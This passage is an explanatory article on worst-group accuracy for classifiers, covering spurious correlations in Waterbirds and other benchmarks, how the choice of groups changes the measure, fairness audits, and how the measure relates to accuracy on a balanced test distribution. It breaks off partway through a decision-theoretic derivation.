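# Worst-group accuracy and the balanced test distribution it implies

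## What is worst-group accuracy, and what does it show that average accuracy hides?

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is a score for classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as photographs or sentences into a fixed set of classes. To compute it, an evaluator splits the test data into groups, measures the percentage of correct answers in each, and reports the lowest. Researchers use it mainly to check whether a classifier relies on a spurious correlation, an association between the correct label and some other property of the input that holds in the training data but may not hold where the classifier is later used.

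The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made it by cutting birds out of one existing photo collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The background doesn't affect the correct label, since a gull is a waterbird even in a bamboo forest, but it predicts the label very well as long as the 95% pattern holds.

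Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does nothing to stop a network from using that pattern. It adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. A rule that labels every bird on a water background "waterbird" and every bird on a land background "landbird" gets about 95% of images right, and the few exceptions have little effect on the average. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of training images of each kind. The last column below adds what the background-only rule would score on them.

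| Waterbirds training images | Number | Share | Accuracy of the background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 72.9% | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95.0%, without using any pixels from the bird. Judged by that average alone, it would pass for a decent bird classifier, but its worst-group accuracy is zero.

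### The measures and their formulas

A group is any subset of the data on which an evaluator computes accuracy separately. An attribute $a$ is a property of the input other than its label $y$. In Waterbirds, the label is waterbird or landbird and the attribute is a water or land background, so there are four groups, one for each combination.

Write $m$ for the number of groups, $f$ for the classifier, and $D_g$ for the test examples that belong to group $g$. The group accuracy is the fraction of those examples that $f$ labels correctly:

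$$\mathrm{acc}_g(f) = \frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbb{1}[f(x)=y]$$

Here $x$ is the input, and the symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the prediction matches the label and 0 when it does not.

The group proportions $p_1,\dots,p_m$ are the shares of the groups in some dataset or population, and they add up to 1. Some authors call them the mixture, others the group prior. Average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by these shares:

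$$\mathrm{Avg}(f) = \sum_{g=1}^{m} p_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g(f)$$

By default, each group's weight is its share of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues weighted their Waterbirds results this way because their test set has different group proportions from their training set. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use each group's share of the test distribution instead.

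Group-balanced accuracy drops the weights and takes the plain mean:

$$\mathrm{Bal}(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m} \mathrm{acc}_g(f)$$

The unweighted mean of the group accuracies equals the accuracy on a test set in which all groups are equally large. Its name varies from paper to paper. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls it "average group accuracy", which is easy to confuse with "average accuracy".

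Worst-group accuracy is the minimum:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g\in\{1,\dots,m\}} \mathrm{acc}_g(f)$$

A mean is never lower than the smallest number in it, so WGA is never higher than group-balanced accuracy or average accuracy, whatever the group proportions $p_g$. Of the three measures, only average accuracy has $p_g$ in its formula.

### A worked case

Take an invented classifier, A, and a population with two groups. One group makes up 95% of the data, and A gets 99% of it right. The other makes up the remaining 5%, and there A gets 60% right. Its average accuracy is

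$$0.95 \times 99\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 97.05\%$$

while its group-balanced accuracy is 79.5% and its WGA is 60%.

In 10,000 cases, A makes 295 mistakes: 95 among the 9,500 members of the large group and 200 among the 500 members of the small one. Members of the small group are forty times as likely to get a wrong answer, but the average accuracy of 97.05% doesn't show this.

How little the average reveals about a small group is easy to work out. Suppose the average accuracy is $A$ and the group's share is $p$. Even if every single mistake falls within that group, its accuracy is at least

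$$1 - \frac{1-A}{p}$$

For classifier A, this lower bound is 41%. The small group could also have no errors at all, with the large group at about 96.9%. An average of 97.05% is therefore compatible with any accuracy from 41% to 100% on the small group. When a group's share is smaller than the overall error rate, the expression is negative and no longer gives a useful bound, so the classifier could be wrong about every member of the group and still have the same average.

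The two measures also respond differently to improvements. If a developer raises A's accuracy on the small group from 60% to 80%, the average goes up by one point and WGA by twenty. If the developer instead eliminates A's 1% error rate on the large group, the average goes up by almost as much, 0.95 points, and WGA does not change. Mahajan and colleagues give the average's sensitivity to large groups as their reason for treating WGA as the better indicator of robustness to spurious correlations. But WGA ignores accuracy on every group except the worst, so a classifier that gets 60% right on both groups has the same WGA as A, even though it is worse overall. Papers in this field normally report both numbers.

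### Where the measure came from

Researchers computed accuracy separately for different groups of people before work on spurious correlations adopted the practice. Sagawa and colleagues cite several of these earlier audits. Hovy and Søgaard (2015) linked the performance of text-tagging software to age, Tatman (2017) examined gender and dialect bias in YouTube's automatic captions, and Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, examined accuracy disparities in commercial gender classification. In such audits, the groups matter for their own sake, because the aim is to find out whether a product works for the people in them.

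The 2019 paper instead uses groups to test whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. It combines the label with an attribute that the researchers already suspect, so that the shortcut gives the right answer in some groups and the wrong one in others. A poor score on waterbirds over land is then evidence that the classifier relies on the background, as well as evidence of a disparity. The paper's main subject was a training method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, but worst-group accuracy is now used well beyond that method. Mahajan and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the measure and describe it as widely used for subpopulation shifts, in which group proportions change between training and test but the data within each group stay the same.

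That paper set three tasks, and later work has kept returning to them:

- Waterbirds is the bird task above, with 56 waterbirds on land as its smallest training group.
- In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the classifier has to tell blond hair from dark, with the person's sex as the attribute, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; the attribute is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence, which in this dataset tends to accompany contradiction, and the smallest of the six groups has 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs.

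### What ordinary training scored

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet50, and a standard language model, BERT, by ERM until both models fit the training data almost perfectly. The test results below are from 2019 and are now historical.

| Task | Average test accuracy | WGA | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 37.3 |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 53.7 |
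| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 16.8 |

The CelebA result is the starkest. The network's average accuracy was nearly 95%, but its accuracy on one group was 41.1%, which is worse than a coin toss because the task has two possible answers. In all three tasks, the smallest group's share of the training data (about 1.2%, 0.9% and 0.7%) is below the average error rate, so the floor worked out above disappears and the average doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy on that group.

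Checking the groups on the training data would not have helped either. Worst-group training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every task. The networks had learned the right answers for the rare training examples, but this did not carry over to new examples of the same kind. To explain this, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes that a trained network classifies the examples that fit the spurious correlation by one shared rule and fits the rest individually, in more fragile ways. He reports that a fixed disturbance of the input flips the network's answer far more often on the individually fitted examples. If that is right, high training accuracy on waterbirds over land is closer to memorisation than to learning the features that distinguish waterbirds.

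Two further results from the 2019 paper show that average accuracy can be high when WGA is low, and can rise when WGA falls. When the researchers stopped ordinary training on Waterbirds after a single pass through the images, average test accuracy was 93.8% and WGA was 6.7%. These figures are close to the 95.0% and zero of the rule that uses the background alone, which suggests that the network learns the shortcut first. On CelebA, the researchers strengthened the penalty on large network weights, a common guard against overfitting. Average accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.8%, while WGA fell from 41.1% to 37.8%. A developer choosing between those two CelebA networks by average accuracy would have picked the one with the lower WGA.

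WGA is still the main measure. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, state their learning goal as maximising it, and Garg and colleagues (2026) name it as their primary metric. In these newer papers, ordinary training still leaves a large gap between average accuracy and WGA, at least with the same sort of network. For a ResNet-50 trained by ERM on Waterbirds, Li and colleagues report an average of 97.3%, the same as in 2019, and a WGA of 72.6%, which is 12.6 points higher than in 2019. Presumably some detail of the training differs, but the results show that two networks with the same average can be more than twelve points apart on their worst group. Li and colleagues also find a gap on CheXpert, a set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays labelled ill or not ill, where ordinary training gives an average of 89.8% and a WGA of 31.2%.

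### A measure without proportions

Average accuracy depends, sometimes heavily, on the group proportions used to weight it. Garg and colleagues include a benchmark of handwritten digits in five classes, where the colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images but is unrelated to it in the test images. They cite earlier work in which ordinary training had an average accuracy of 20.1%, about what a rule based on colour alone would get by chance. The same rule would score 99.5% if the groups were weighted by their training proportions. Its WGA is zero under both weightings, because the minimum across groups doesn't depend on weights.

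That independence is convenient but a little strange. People normally read an accuracy figure as a forecast of how often a classifier will be right on some stream of cases, and any such stream contains the groups in some proportion. WGA gives the 56 waterbirds on land the same standing as the 3,498 landbirds on land, which looks very much like assuming that the groups are equally common. Mahajan and colleagues make that assumption explicit in designing their own method, where they consider it reasonable to treat all groups as equally frequent if the test proportions are unknown. Sagawa and colleagues, using the same measure, allowed the test distribution to be any mixture of the groups. So WGA seems to imply some group proportions even though it ignores them, and it is not obvious from the formula which ones.

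## How does the choice of groups change what is measured?

The proportions that WGA implies depend on how the groups are defined, and researchers define them in three main ways. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and sorted earlier research by this choice. Work on spurious correlations mostly uses one group for each combination of label and attribute. Work on class imbalance uses the labels alone. Work on fairness often uses only a sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, and tries to raise performance for the worst-off group, an aim known as minimax fairness. The choice of groups also determines which changes in group proportions a high WGA protects against.

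The same classifier can get three very different scores on the same data. The table below shows the scores on the Waterbirds training images for a rule that labels every image by its background alone.

| Groups formed by | Accuracy of the background-only rule in each group | WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Landbirds 95.0%, waterbirds 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Attribute | Land background 98.4%, water background 85.2% | 85.2% |
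| Label and attribute | 100% in two groups, 0% in the other two | 0% |

The reason is that the accuracy of a large group is itself an average. If a group $G$ consists of smaller cells $h$, then

$$\mathrm{acc}_G(f) = \sum_{h\subset G} \frac{p_h}{p_G}\,\mathrm{acc}_h(f)$$

where $p_h/p_G$ is the cell's share of the group. Among the waterbirds, the cell on water has a weight of 95% and the cell on land only 5%, so the rule's total failure on the second cell barely shows. Splitting groups further can therefore lower WGA or leave it where it is, but never raise it. It also means that WGA is only free of proportions down to the level of the groups. Below that level it is an ordinary average accuracy and depends on the mix of cases inside each group.

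### Classes as groups

Accuracy within a class is also called recall, the share of the class's members that the classifier labels correctly. When the groups are the classes, WGA is the lowest recall of any class. With two classes, it is the lower of the true-positive rate (recall on the positives) and the true-negative rate (recall on the negatives).

The lowest per-class recall reveals when a classifier does badly on a rare class. A program that labels every Waterbirds training image "landbird" is right 76.8% of the time, but its recall on waterbirds is zero. The measure doesn't reveal a shortcut that works for most members of every class, such as the background-only rule, which scores 95.0%. If an evaluator spread each class evenly over the two backgrounds, the same rule would have a recall of 50% on both classes. So the lowest recall can expose such a shortcut only on data where the correlation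 it relies on is weaker than in training.

### Label and attribute together

When each group is a pair of a label and an attribute value, a rule that uses only the background is either always right or always wrong within a group, so its failures are not averaged with its successes. Sagawa and colleagues chose their groups for this reason. For example, the Waterbirds classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly classifies 97.3% of landbirds on land but 56.5% of waterbirds on land.

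With two classes and two attribute values, the four group accuracies are the true-positive and true-negative rates for each attribute value. Several fairness measures also use these rates. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) write six fairness measures as differences between a protected group and everyone else, including equal opportunity (the difference in true-positive rates) and predictive equality (the difference in false-positive rates). A classifier that is 60% accurate in all four groups scores a perfect zero on both, but its WGA is 60% because WGA measures the lowest rate rather than the gaps between rates.

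The attribute paired with the label can be both sensitive and a suspected shortcut. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) pair hair colour with gender in CelebA, fluid around the lungs with sex in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease with sex in brain scans. They point out that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot. An evaluator looking at the scans would therefore have no reason to suspect this shortcut, and has to take the groups from the patients' records.

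### A sensitive attribute alone

Suppose the groups are men and women, and the task is to detect a disease. Each group now contains both sick and healthy people, possibly in different proportions. Write $\pi_a$ for the share of positives in group $a$. The group's accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_a = \pi_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{TNR}_a$$

where TPR and TNR are the true-positive and true-negative rates. A classifier that always answers "negative" has a TPR of zero and a TNR of 100% in every group. In a group with 10% positives it scores 90%, and in a group with 50% positives it scores 50%. It treats everyone identically and detects nobody's disease, and yet one group appears to fare 40 points worse.

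The effect also occurs with useful classifiers. One with a TPR of 60% and a TNR of 95% in both groups would have an accuracy of 91.5% in the first group and 77.5% in the second, so its WGA would be 77.5%. If the share of positives in the second group fell, WGA would rise without any change to the classifier. WGA therefore depends on the class balance within each group, though not on the groups' sizes.

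The task in *CivilComments*, a widely used set of online comments, is to recognise toxic ones. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) counts 48,870 comments that mention men, of which 15.05% are toxic, and finds that the percentage differs between identities. A program that never flags anything would be about 85% accurate on the comments that mention men, and its accuracy for any other identity would depend on how often comments that mention that identity are toxic.

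There are two ways to deal with this. An evaluator can equalise the class shares, in the sense that Achara and colleagues use when they call a training set balanced by an attribute: each label is about equally common in every attribute group. Equal error rates then give equal accuracies. Or the evaluator can change the measure and weight the classes equally within each group. The result is worst-group balanced accuracy:

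$$\mathrm{WGBA}(f) = \min_{a}\ \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_a+\mathrm{TNR}_a}{2}$$

Worst-group balanced accuracy takes the mean accuracy across classes inside each group and then the minimum across groups, so the share $\pi_a$ no longer appears. The classifier that always answers "negative" gets 50% in every group, as a coin toss would, and the classifier with rates of 60% and 95% gets 77.5% in both groups. This metric is easily confused with group-balanced accuracy, which is a plain mean across groups.

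This measure is more lenient than WGA over label-attribute pairs, because a high true-negative rate can make up for a low true-positive rate. The always-negative classifier scores 50% on this measure and zero on WGA. Equal weights also make the score depend on very few examples when a class is rare. In the most extreme case that Brzezinski and colleagues examine, a dataset of 56 examples has only two from the rare class, one in each group, so each group's recall on that class is either 0% or 100%. They go through every possible pattern of right and wrong answers for datasets of this size and find that equal opportunity is more sensitive to class imbalance than the plain difference in accuracy. That result concerns how a measure's possible values are distributed if all patterns are equally likely, so it doesn't contradict the calculation above, but it is a reason not to read much into a rate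 based on a handful of cases.

### A fairness audit where the two measures disagree

A simulated audit in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) shows how much the choice of groups can matter. The 2025 date is that of the preprint's first version, *Feature-Wise Mixing for Mitigating Contextual Bias in Predictive Supervised Learning*, which had a different subject. The audit study is a later rewrite.

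Tomar built four yes-or-no prediction tasks, including income and employment, from the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. The groups were nine race codes, two sexes and the 18 combinations of race and sex, so every group mixed positive and negative cases. For each task, Tomar trained models on 28 splits of the data, with five random seeds per split, and compared ordinary training with four methods meant to reduce unfairness.

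One of the four, threshold optimisation, is a post-processor, so it changes how the trained model's scores become answers without changing the model. The model gives each person a score, and everyone above a threshold gets a "yes". Threshold optimisation picks a separate threshold for each group so that true-positive and false-positive rates match across groups, a condition called equalised odds. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered WGA over the combinations of race and sex by 13.3 points, but worst-group balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points.

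Tomar attributes this to the models' different operating points, meaning different trade-offs between missed positives and false alarms. The post-processor sets its thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, while the other methods keep the default threshold, which suits plain accuracy. In an invented group with 10% positives, a TPR of 40% and a TNR of 98% give an accuracy of 92.2% and a balanced accuracy of 69%. Lowering the threshold until the TPR is 70% and the TNR 82% reduces accuracy to 80.8% but raises balanced accuracy to 76%. The group then gets nine times as many false alarms and half as many missed cases, and whether that is a loss depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

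Tomar therefore regards most of the 13.3 points as a change of operating point and not a real loss to the worst-off people. This seems right, but balanced accuracy is not neutral either, since the post-processor was built to maximise it. It favours that method much as plain accuracy favours the others. Tomar also calls balanced accuracy invariant to the operating point, which is too strong, because it moved by seven points in the example above. Unlike plain accuracy, though, it does not reward agreeing with whichever class is more common.

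The measure also affects a second result. Tomar examined cases where a method had narrowed a gap between races or between the sexes by at least one point. A case was flagged if a gap across the combinations of race and sex had widened by a point, or if the worst combination had lost at least half a point. As a baseline, Tomar applied the same test to pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random seed.

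| Method | Flagged, using WGA | Flagged, using worst-group balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, different seed (baseline) | 55.0% | 50.2% |
| Reweighing the training examples | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| Mixing examples across states and years | 36.2% | 40.5% |
| Mixing examples across protected groups | 65.4% | 46.8% |
| Threshold optimisation | 94.2% | 74.6% |

Threshold optimisation stays well above the baseline in both columns, so Tomar's main complaint about it survives. It also cost the whole population 13.3 points of accuracy, or 5.7 points of balanced accuracy, which makes it a case of "levelling down", where a method meets a fairness condition by making results worse for everyone. But mixing across protected groups goes from above the baseline to below it. An auditor using WGA would suspect that method of harming a subgroup, and an auditor using the balanced version would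 not. (Tomar writes that every rate falls under the second measure. The rate for mixing across states and years in fact rises.)

The minimum also doesn't show which group is worst. In 73.4% of the cases where the post-processor lowered the worst group's accuracy, the worst combination of race and sex changed. Much of that is noise, since the figure was 58.4% for ordinary models with different seeds, but it means that a fall in WGA is often the difference between the accuracies of two different sets of people.

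All these results come from a single-author preprint that used survey data and simple models, mostly logistic regression. Repeating the experiment with random forests gave nearly the same share of flags for the post-processor, 93.5%.

### Overlapping groups in CivilComments

So far each example has belonged to exactly one group, but text about people can belong to several groups or to none. The version of CivilComments in WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing models under changed conditions, marks which of eight identities a comment mentions, among them Black, White, Muslim, Christian, male and female. Combining each identity with the two labels gives 16 groups. A comment about Black women falls into at least two of them, and a comment that mentions none of the identities falls into none.

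WGA can still be computed when groups overlap, because a minimum of 16 accuracies doesn't require the groups to be separate. But the shares of the groups no longer add up to 1, so average accuracy isn't the weighted mean of the group accuracies. Group-balanced accuracy counts a comment once for every group it belongs to, and comments drawn to give one identity its equal share also add to the shares of other identities.

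Each combination of identities could in principle be its own group, but eight identities allow 256 combinations, or 512 with the labels, and most would contain few comments or none. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) considers training on all the combinations inefficient and uses only four groups, formed by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions the identity "Black". It still tests on all 16 groups and reports the lowest accuracy. *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence* (2021), which uses the comments to study how common toxicity is and not to compute WGA, drops comments that mention several identities of the same category, such as both male and female, so that no comment is counted twice. This excludes, for instance, comments about relations between men and women.

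Pairing each identity with a toxicity label affects what CivilComments measures more than the overlap between groups does. If groups were defined by identity alone, a program that never flags anything would score 85% on comments about men, but with pairs its WGA is zero. Pairs also show the direction of the errors. The lowest group accuracy for the classifier in *Fisher-Glass Learning* is 44.0%, on non-toxic comments that mention Black people, so it wrongly flags 56% of them. It is right on 60.1% of non-toxic comments that mention Muslims. A single accuracy for each identity would have combined these false alarms with results on toxic comments, and the reader could not have told over-flagging from under-flagging.

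### Groups that are too coarse, wrong or unknown

An evaluator can only form groups from attributes that somebody has recorded and thought to check. If the groups are too coarse, averaging can hide failures. For example, a classifier might be tested on four equally large subgroups, formed from two races and two sexes. If it is 95% accurate on men of the first race and women of the second, and 65% accurate on the other two subgroups, its accuracy is exactly 80% for each race and each sex. An audit that checked race and sex separately would find no disparity, although half the population gets seven times as many errors as the other half. This problem is called fairness gerrymandering, a term for which Tomar cites Kearns and colleagues (2018).

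Using finer groups helps only until the groups become too small to test. Tomar left out every combination of race and sex with fewer than 25 people in the test data, and on average 12.2 of the 18 remained. The worst group in that audit is therefore the worst among those with at least 25 people. Some official rules have a similar threshold. According to Tomar, the rules for New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software allow auditors to exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. The smallest training groups in Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI are all below that share, so an auditor applying the same rule to the training data could exclude all three.

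Sagawa and colleagues tested how group DRO performs when its groups are wrong. On CelebA, they withheld the spurious attribute, the person's sex. They instead supplied a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and four others chosen as distractions: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. These five yes-or-no attributes and the two-way label make 64 groups. The team then measured accuracy on the four original groups, defined by hair colour and sex.

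| Training on CelebA, all with a strong weight penalty | WGA on the four original groups |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.8% |
| Group DRO with 64 groups from imperfect attributes | 78.9% |
| Group DRO with the exact attribute | 86.7% |

Training with the imperfect groups gained 41.1 points, compared with 48.9 for the exact ones. Lipstick is a good proxy for sex in celebrity photographs, and a weaker proxy would presumably have helped less. The result is encouraging for training with imperfect groups, but it doesn't show that they are adequate for evaluation. Sagawa and colleagues could report 78.9% only because they had the exact attribute for the test images. Without it, they would have had to compute WGA on the 64 groups, which is a different quantity.

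Often nobody has the exact attribute. Tomar lists the usual reasons: institutions never collected it, people decline to give it, or the records are inconsistent. Knijnenburg, Zhu and Zhang note that most methods for reducing unfairness assume demographic information is available, and they try to infer the missing information from the limited part that exists. In Tomar's experiment, hiding race and sex labels changed which method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. This was less often than when Tomar reran the full audit with a new seed, which also drew a new sample of the data and changed the recommendation in 53.8%. But Tomar hid the labels only from the training and prediction steps and kept them for the evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show how far off a WGA figure would be if the evaluator lacked them too.

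When the attribute labels are missing altogether, developers can still choose among models by accuracy on the worst class. Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models and found this "surprisingly effective" at picking models with a good WGA. On Waterbirds, the validation set helps. Sagawa and colleagues spread each class in it evenly over land and water, so a rule that uses only the background would get about 50% on each class, and its low worst-class accuracy would rule it out. A validation set split off from the skewed training images would not expose the rule in this way, because the rule gets 95.0% on both classes of those images.

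## In what sense does worst-group accuracy assume a balanced test distribution?

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, formally assume a test distribution in which every combination of label and attribute is equally common and the data within each group are distributed as in training. They write that these two assumptions "underlie the group robustness literature". They support this with an exact equivalence that involves group-balanced accuracy, and mention worst-group accuracy only afterwards, as another popular criterion.

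Whether WGA also assumes a balanced test distribution depends on what the claim means. It could mean that WGA treats groups the same regardless of size, which is true if the groups are defined partly by the label. It could mean that WGA equals accuracy on a balanced test set, which is false in general. Or it could mean that the classifier with the highest WGA is also the most accurate on a balanced test set, which is true only under certain conditions.

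### A guarantee over every mixture

Take a fixed classifier $f$ and a population with group proportions $q_1,\dots,q_m$. If the data within each group stay the same, the classifier's accuracy there is its average accuracy with $q$ as the weights:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_q(f)=\sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g(f)$$

The weights $q_g$ add up to 1, and no group accuracy is below $\mathrm{WGA}(f)$, so

$$\mathrm{Acc}_q(f)\ \ge\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\mathrm{WGA}(f)$$

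The two sides are equal when the whole population belongs to the worst group. WGA is therefore the lowest accuracy that any group proportions can produce:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{q}\ \mathrm{Acc}_q(f)$$

Sagawa and colleagues use the same argument for the loss. They note that a weighted sum reaches its extreme at a corner of the set of mixtures, where one group has all the weight.

The hypothetical classifier A is right on 99% of the large group and 60% of the small group. As the small group's share of the test distribution grows from 0% to 100%, A's accuracy falls linearly from 99% to 60%. A's WGA is 60%, its accuracy when the test distribution contains only the small group, whereas its accuracy on a uniform mixture of the two groups is 79.5%.

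If a single classifier's WGA corresponds to any test distribution, it is a very lopsided one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes WGA as an insight into performance when the test distribution leans heavily towards the hardest group. The distribution also changes between classifiers, because different classifiers have different worst groups. No fixed group proportions could reproduce WGA for all of them. Some group must have a positive share, and a classifier that is right about everything in that group and wrong about everything else has a positive accuracy but a WGA of zero.

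The guarantee has two limits. It covers only the groups that occur in the test distribution, because Mahajan and colleagues take the minimum over those groups, and adding another can lower worst-group accuracy. The guarantee also requires the distribution within each group to stay the same, which the paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets calls a strong assumption. When the researchers shifted the mix of bird species within a minority group of Waterbirds, most of the existing methods they compared lost a lot of worst-group accuracy. PDE, which had scored slightly higher than their own method on the unaltered data, dropped by about 34.7%.

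### Equal standing, whatever the size

The formula for WGA doesn't include group sizes, so in that sense WGA treats the groups as a balanced test set would. It treats the classes this way only if the groups are defined partly by label. If they are defined by a sensitive attribute alone, the class balance within each group still affects the score.

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) gives groups equal standing but not equal weight, since the worst group gets all of the weight and the others get none. With four groups, group-balanced accuracy gives each a quarter of the weight, which Tsirigotis and colleagues describe as caring equally about performing well in all groups.

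### How far apart the two errors can be

The gap between WGA and accuracy on a balanced test set has limits, which are easier to see with errors than with accuracies. Write $e_g = 1-\mathrm{acc}_g$ for the error in group $g$, $\bar e$ for the unweighted mean of these errors (the balanced error), and $e_{\max}$ for the largest of them (the worst-group error). Then

$$\bar e\ \le\ e_{\max}\ \le\ m\,\bar e$$

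The left side holds because a mean never exceeds the largest number in it. The right side holds because $m\bar e$ is the sum of all the group errors, and no single error can exceed the sum. The worst-group error equals the balanced error when all groups have the same error, and is $m$ times the balanced error when all the mistakes fall in one group. Classifier A has a balanced error of 20.5% and a worst-group error of 40%, close to the 41% maximum for two groups with that balanced error.

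In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) study a training set with a majority and a minority group and a test set with equal numbers of both. They justify the balanced test set by noting that its loss is "of the same order" as the worst-group loss. With two groups, the worst-group loss is at most twice the balanced loss. For class imbalance, they prove that in the worst case no training method can bring the excess error below a constant times $1/n_{\min}^{1/3}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. A factor of two would change only the constant in this bound.

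The inequality holds for the errors themselves but not for excess error, which is the error above the lowest that any classifier could achieve on the balanced test set. The best possible classifier for a balanced test set has zero excess error there by definition, but its WGA can still be well below the best achievable.

The uniform mixture is special in one respect. As the example of classifier A showed, the error in a group is at most the overall error divided by the group's share. Whichever group is the worst, therefore,

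$$e_{\max}\ \le\ \frac{1-\mathrm{Acc}_q(f)}{\min_g q_g}$$

The smallest of $m$ shares can't be larger than $1/m$, and only the uniform mixture reaches that value. If nobody knows in advance which group will be the worst, a balanced test set therefore gives the tightest bound on it. The difference is large on the three tasks from 2019:

| Task | Groups | Maximum ratio of worst-group error to balanced error | Maximum ratio of worst-group error to average error, at training proportions |
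|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4 | 4 | 86 |
| CelebA | 4 | 4 | 117 |
| MultiNLI | 6 | 6 | 136 |

An error of 3% on a balanced Waterbirds test set guarantees that no group has an error above 12%, whereas the same error at the training proportions puts no limit on the worst group's error. This seems to be the best argument for treating a balanced test set as a stand-in for WGA, but it weakens as the number of groups grows. With the 64 groups that Sagawa and colleagues formed from imperfect attributes, a balanced error of 1.6% could mean that every answer in one group is wrong.

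### Which classifier comes out best

Developers often care more about which classifier to choose than about its exact score. If the same classifier always scored highest on both WGA and group-balanced accuracy, the difference between the two numbers would hardly matter.

Worst-group accuracy and accuracy on a balanced test distribution don't always rank classifiers the same way. Suppose a hypothetical classifier B gets 95% of the large group and 79% of the small group right, while another, C, gets 84% of both. B has the higher accuracy on a test set split equally between the groups (87% versus 84%), but C has the higher worst-group accuracy (84% versus 79%).

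| Classifier | Large group | Small group | Accuracy at 95:5 | Accuracy at 50:50 | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | **97.05%** | 79.5% | 60% |
| B | 95% | 79% | 94.2% | **87%** | 79% |
| C | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% | **84%** |

A is the most accurate when the large group makes up 95% of the data, B is the most accurate on a balanced test set, and C has the highest WGA. If the small group's share is $q$, the three accuracies in percent are $99-39q$, $95-16q$ and $84$. A is the most accurate until the small group reaches 17.4% of the data, and B is from there until 68.75%. C is the most accurate only above 68.75%, when the group labelled small is actually the majority.

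A developer who chooses C over B because of its higher WGA is not acting as if the groups were equally common. C is 5 points more accurate than B on the small group but 11 points less accurate on the large one, which makes it 3 points less accurate on a balanced test set. C would still have the higher WGA if its gain on the small group were only 1 point.

Worst-group accuracy and the unweighted mean of the group accuracies agree when the worst group gains more than the other groups lose. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives an example with a linear classifier on two subpopulations. Ordinary training gets 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, while training on the worst group's loss gets 83% and 82% right. The majority loses 14 points and the minority gains 24, so the unweighted mean rises from 77.5% to 82.5% and worst-group accuracy rises from 58%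 to 82%.

### The least favourable mixture

C is the best of the three classifiers for some mixtures, but not for the uniform one. Decision theory has a name for the mixtures that matter here and a theorem about when they exist. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, showed that a statistical decision problem can be treated as a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, between two players conventionally called "nature" and the statistician. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* defines nature's mixed strategy as a probability distribution over possible states of the world, and the statistician's as a decision rule that may involve chance. Here, nature picks the group proportions $q$, and the statistician picks the classifier $f$.

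The outcome can depend on who moves first. If nature has to reveal $q$, the statistician answers with the most accurate classifier for that mixture and gets

$$V(q)=\max_{f}\ \mathrm{Acc}_q(f)$$

Nature expects this reply, so it picks the group proportions $q$ that minimize $V(q)$, the best achievable accuracy. These proportions are called the least favourable mixture. If the statistician moves first instead, nature puts all the weight on the chosen classifier's worst group. The statistician's accuracy is then $\mathrm{WGA}(f)$, so the best choice is the classifier with the highest WGA.

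For any classifier $f$ and any mixture $q$,

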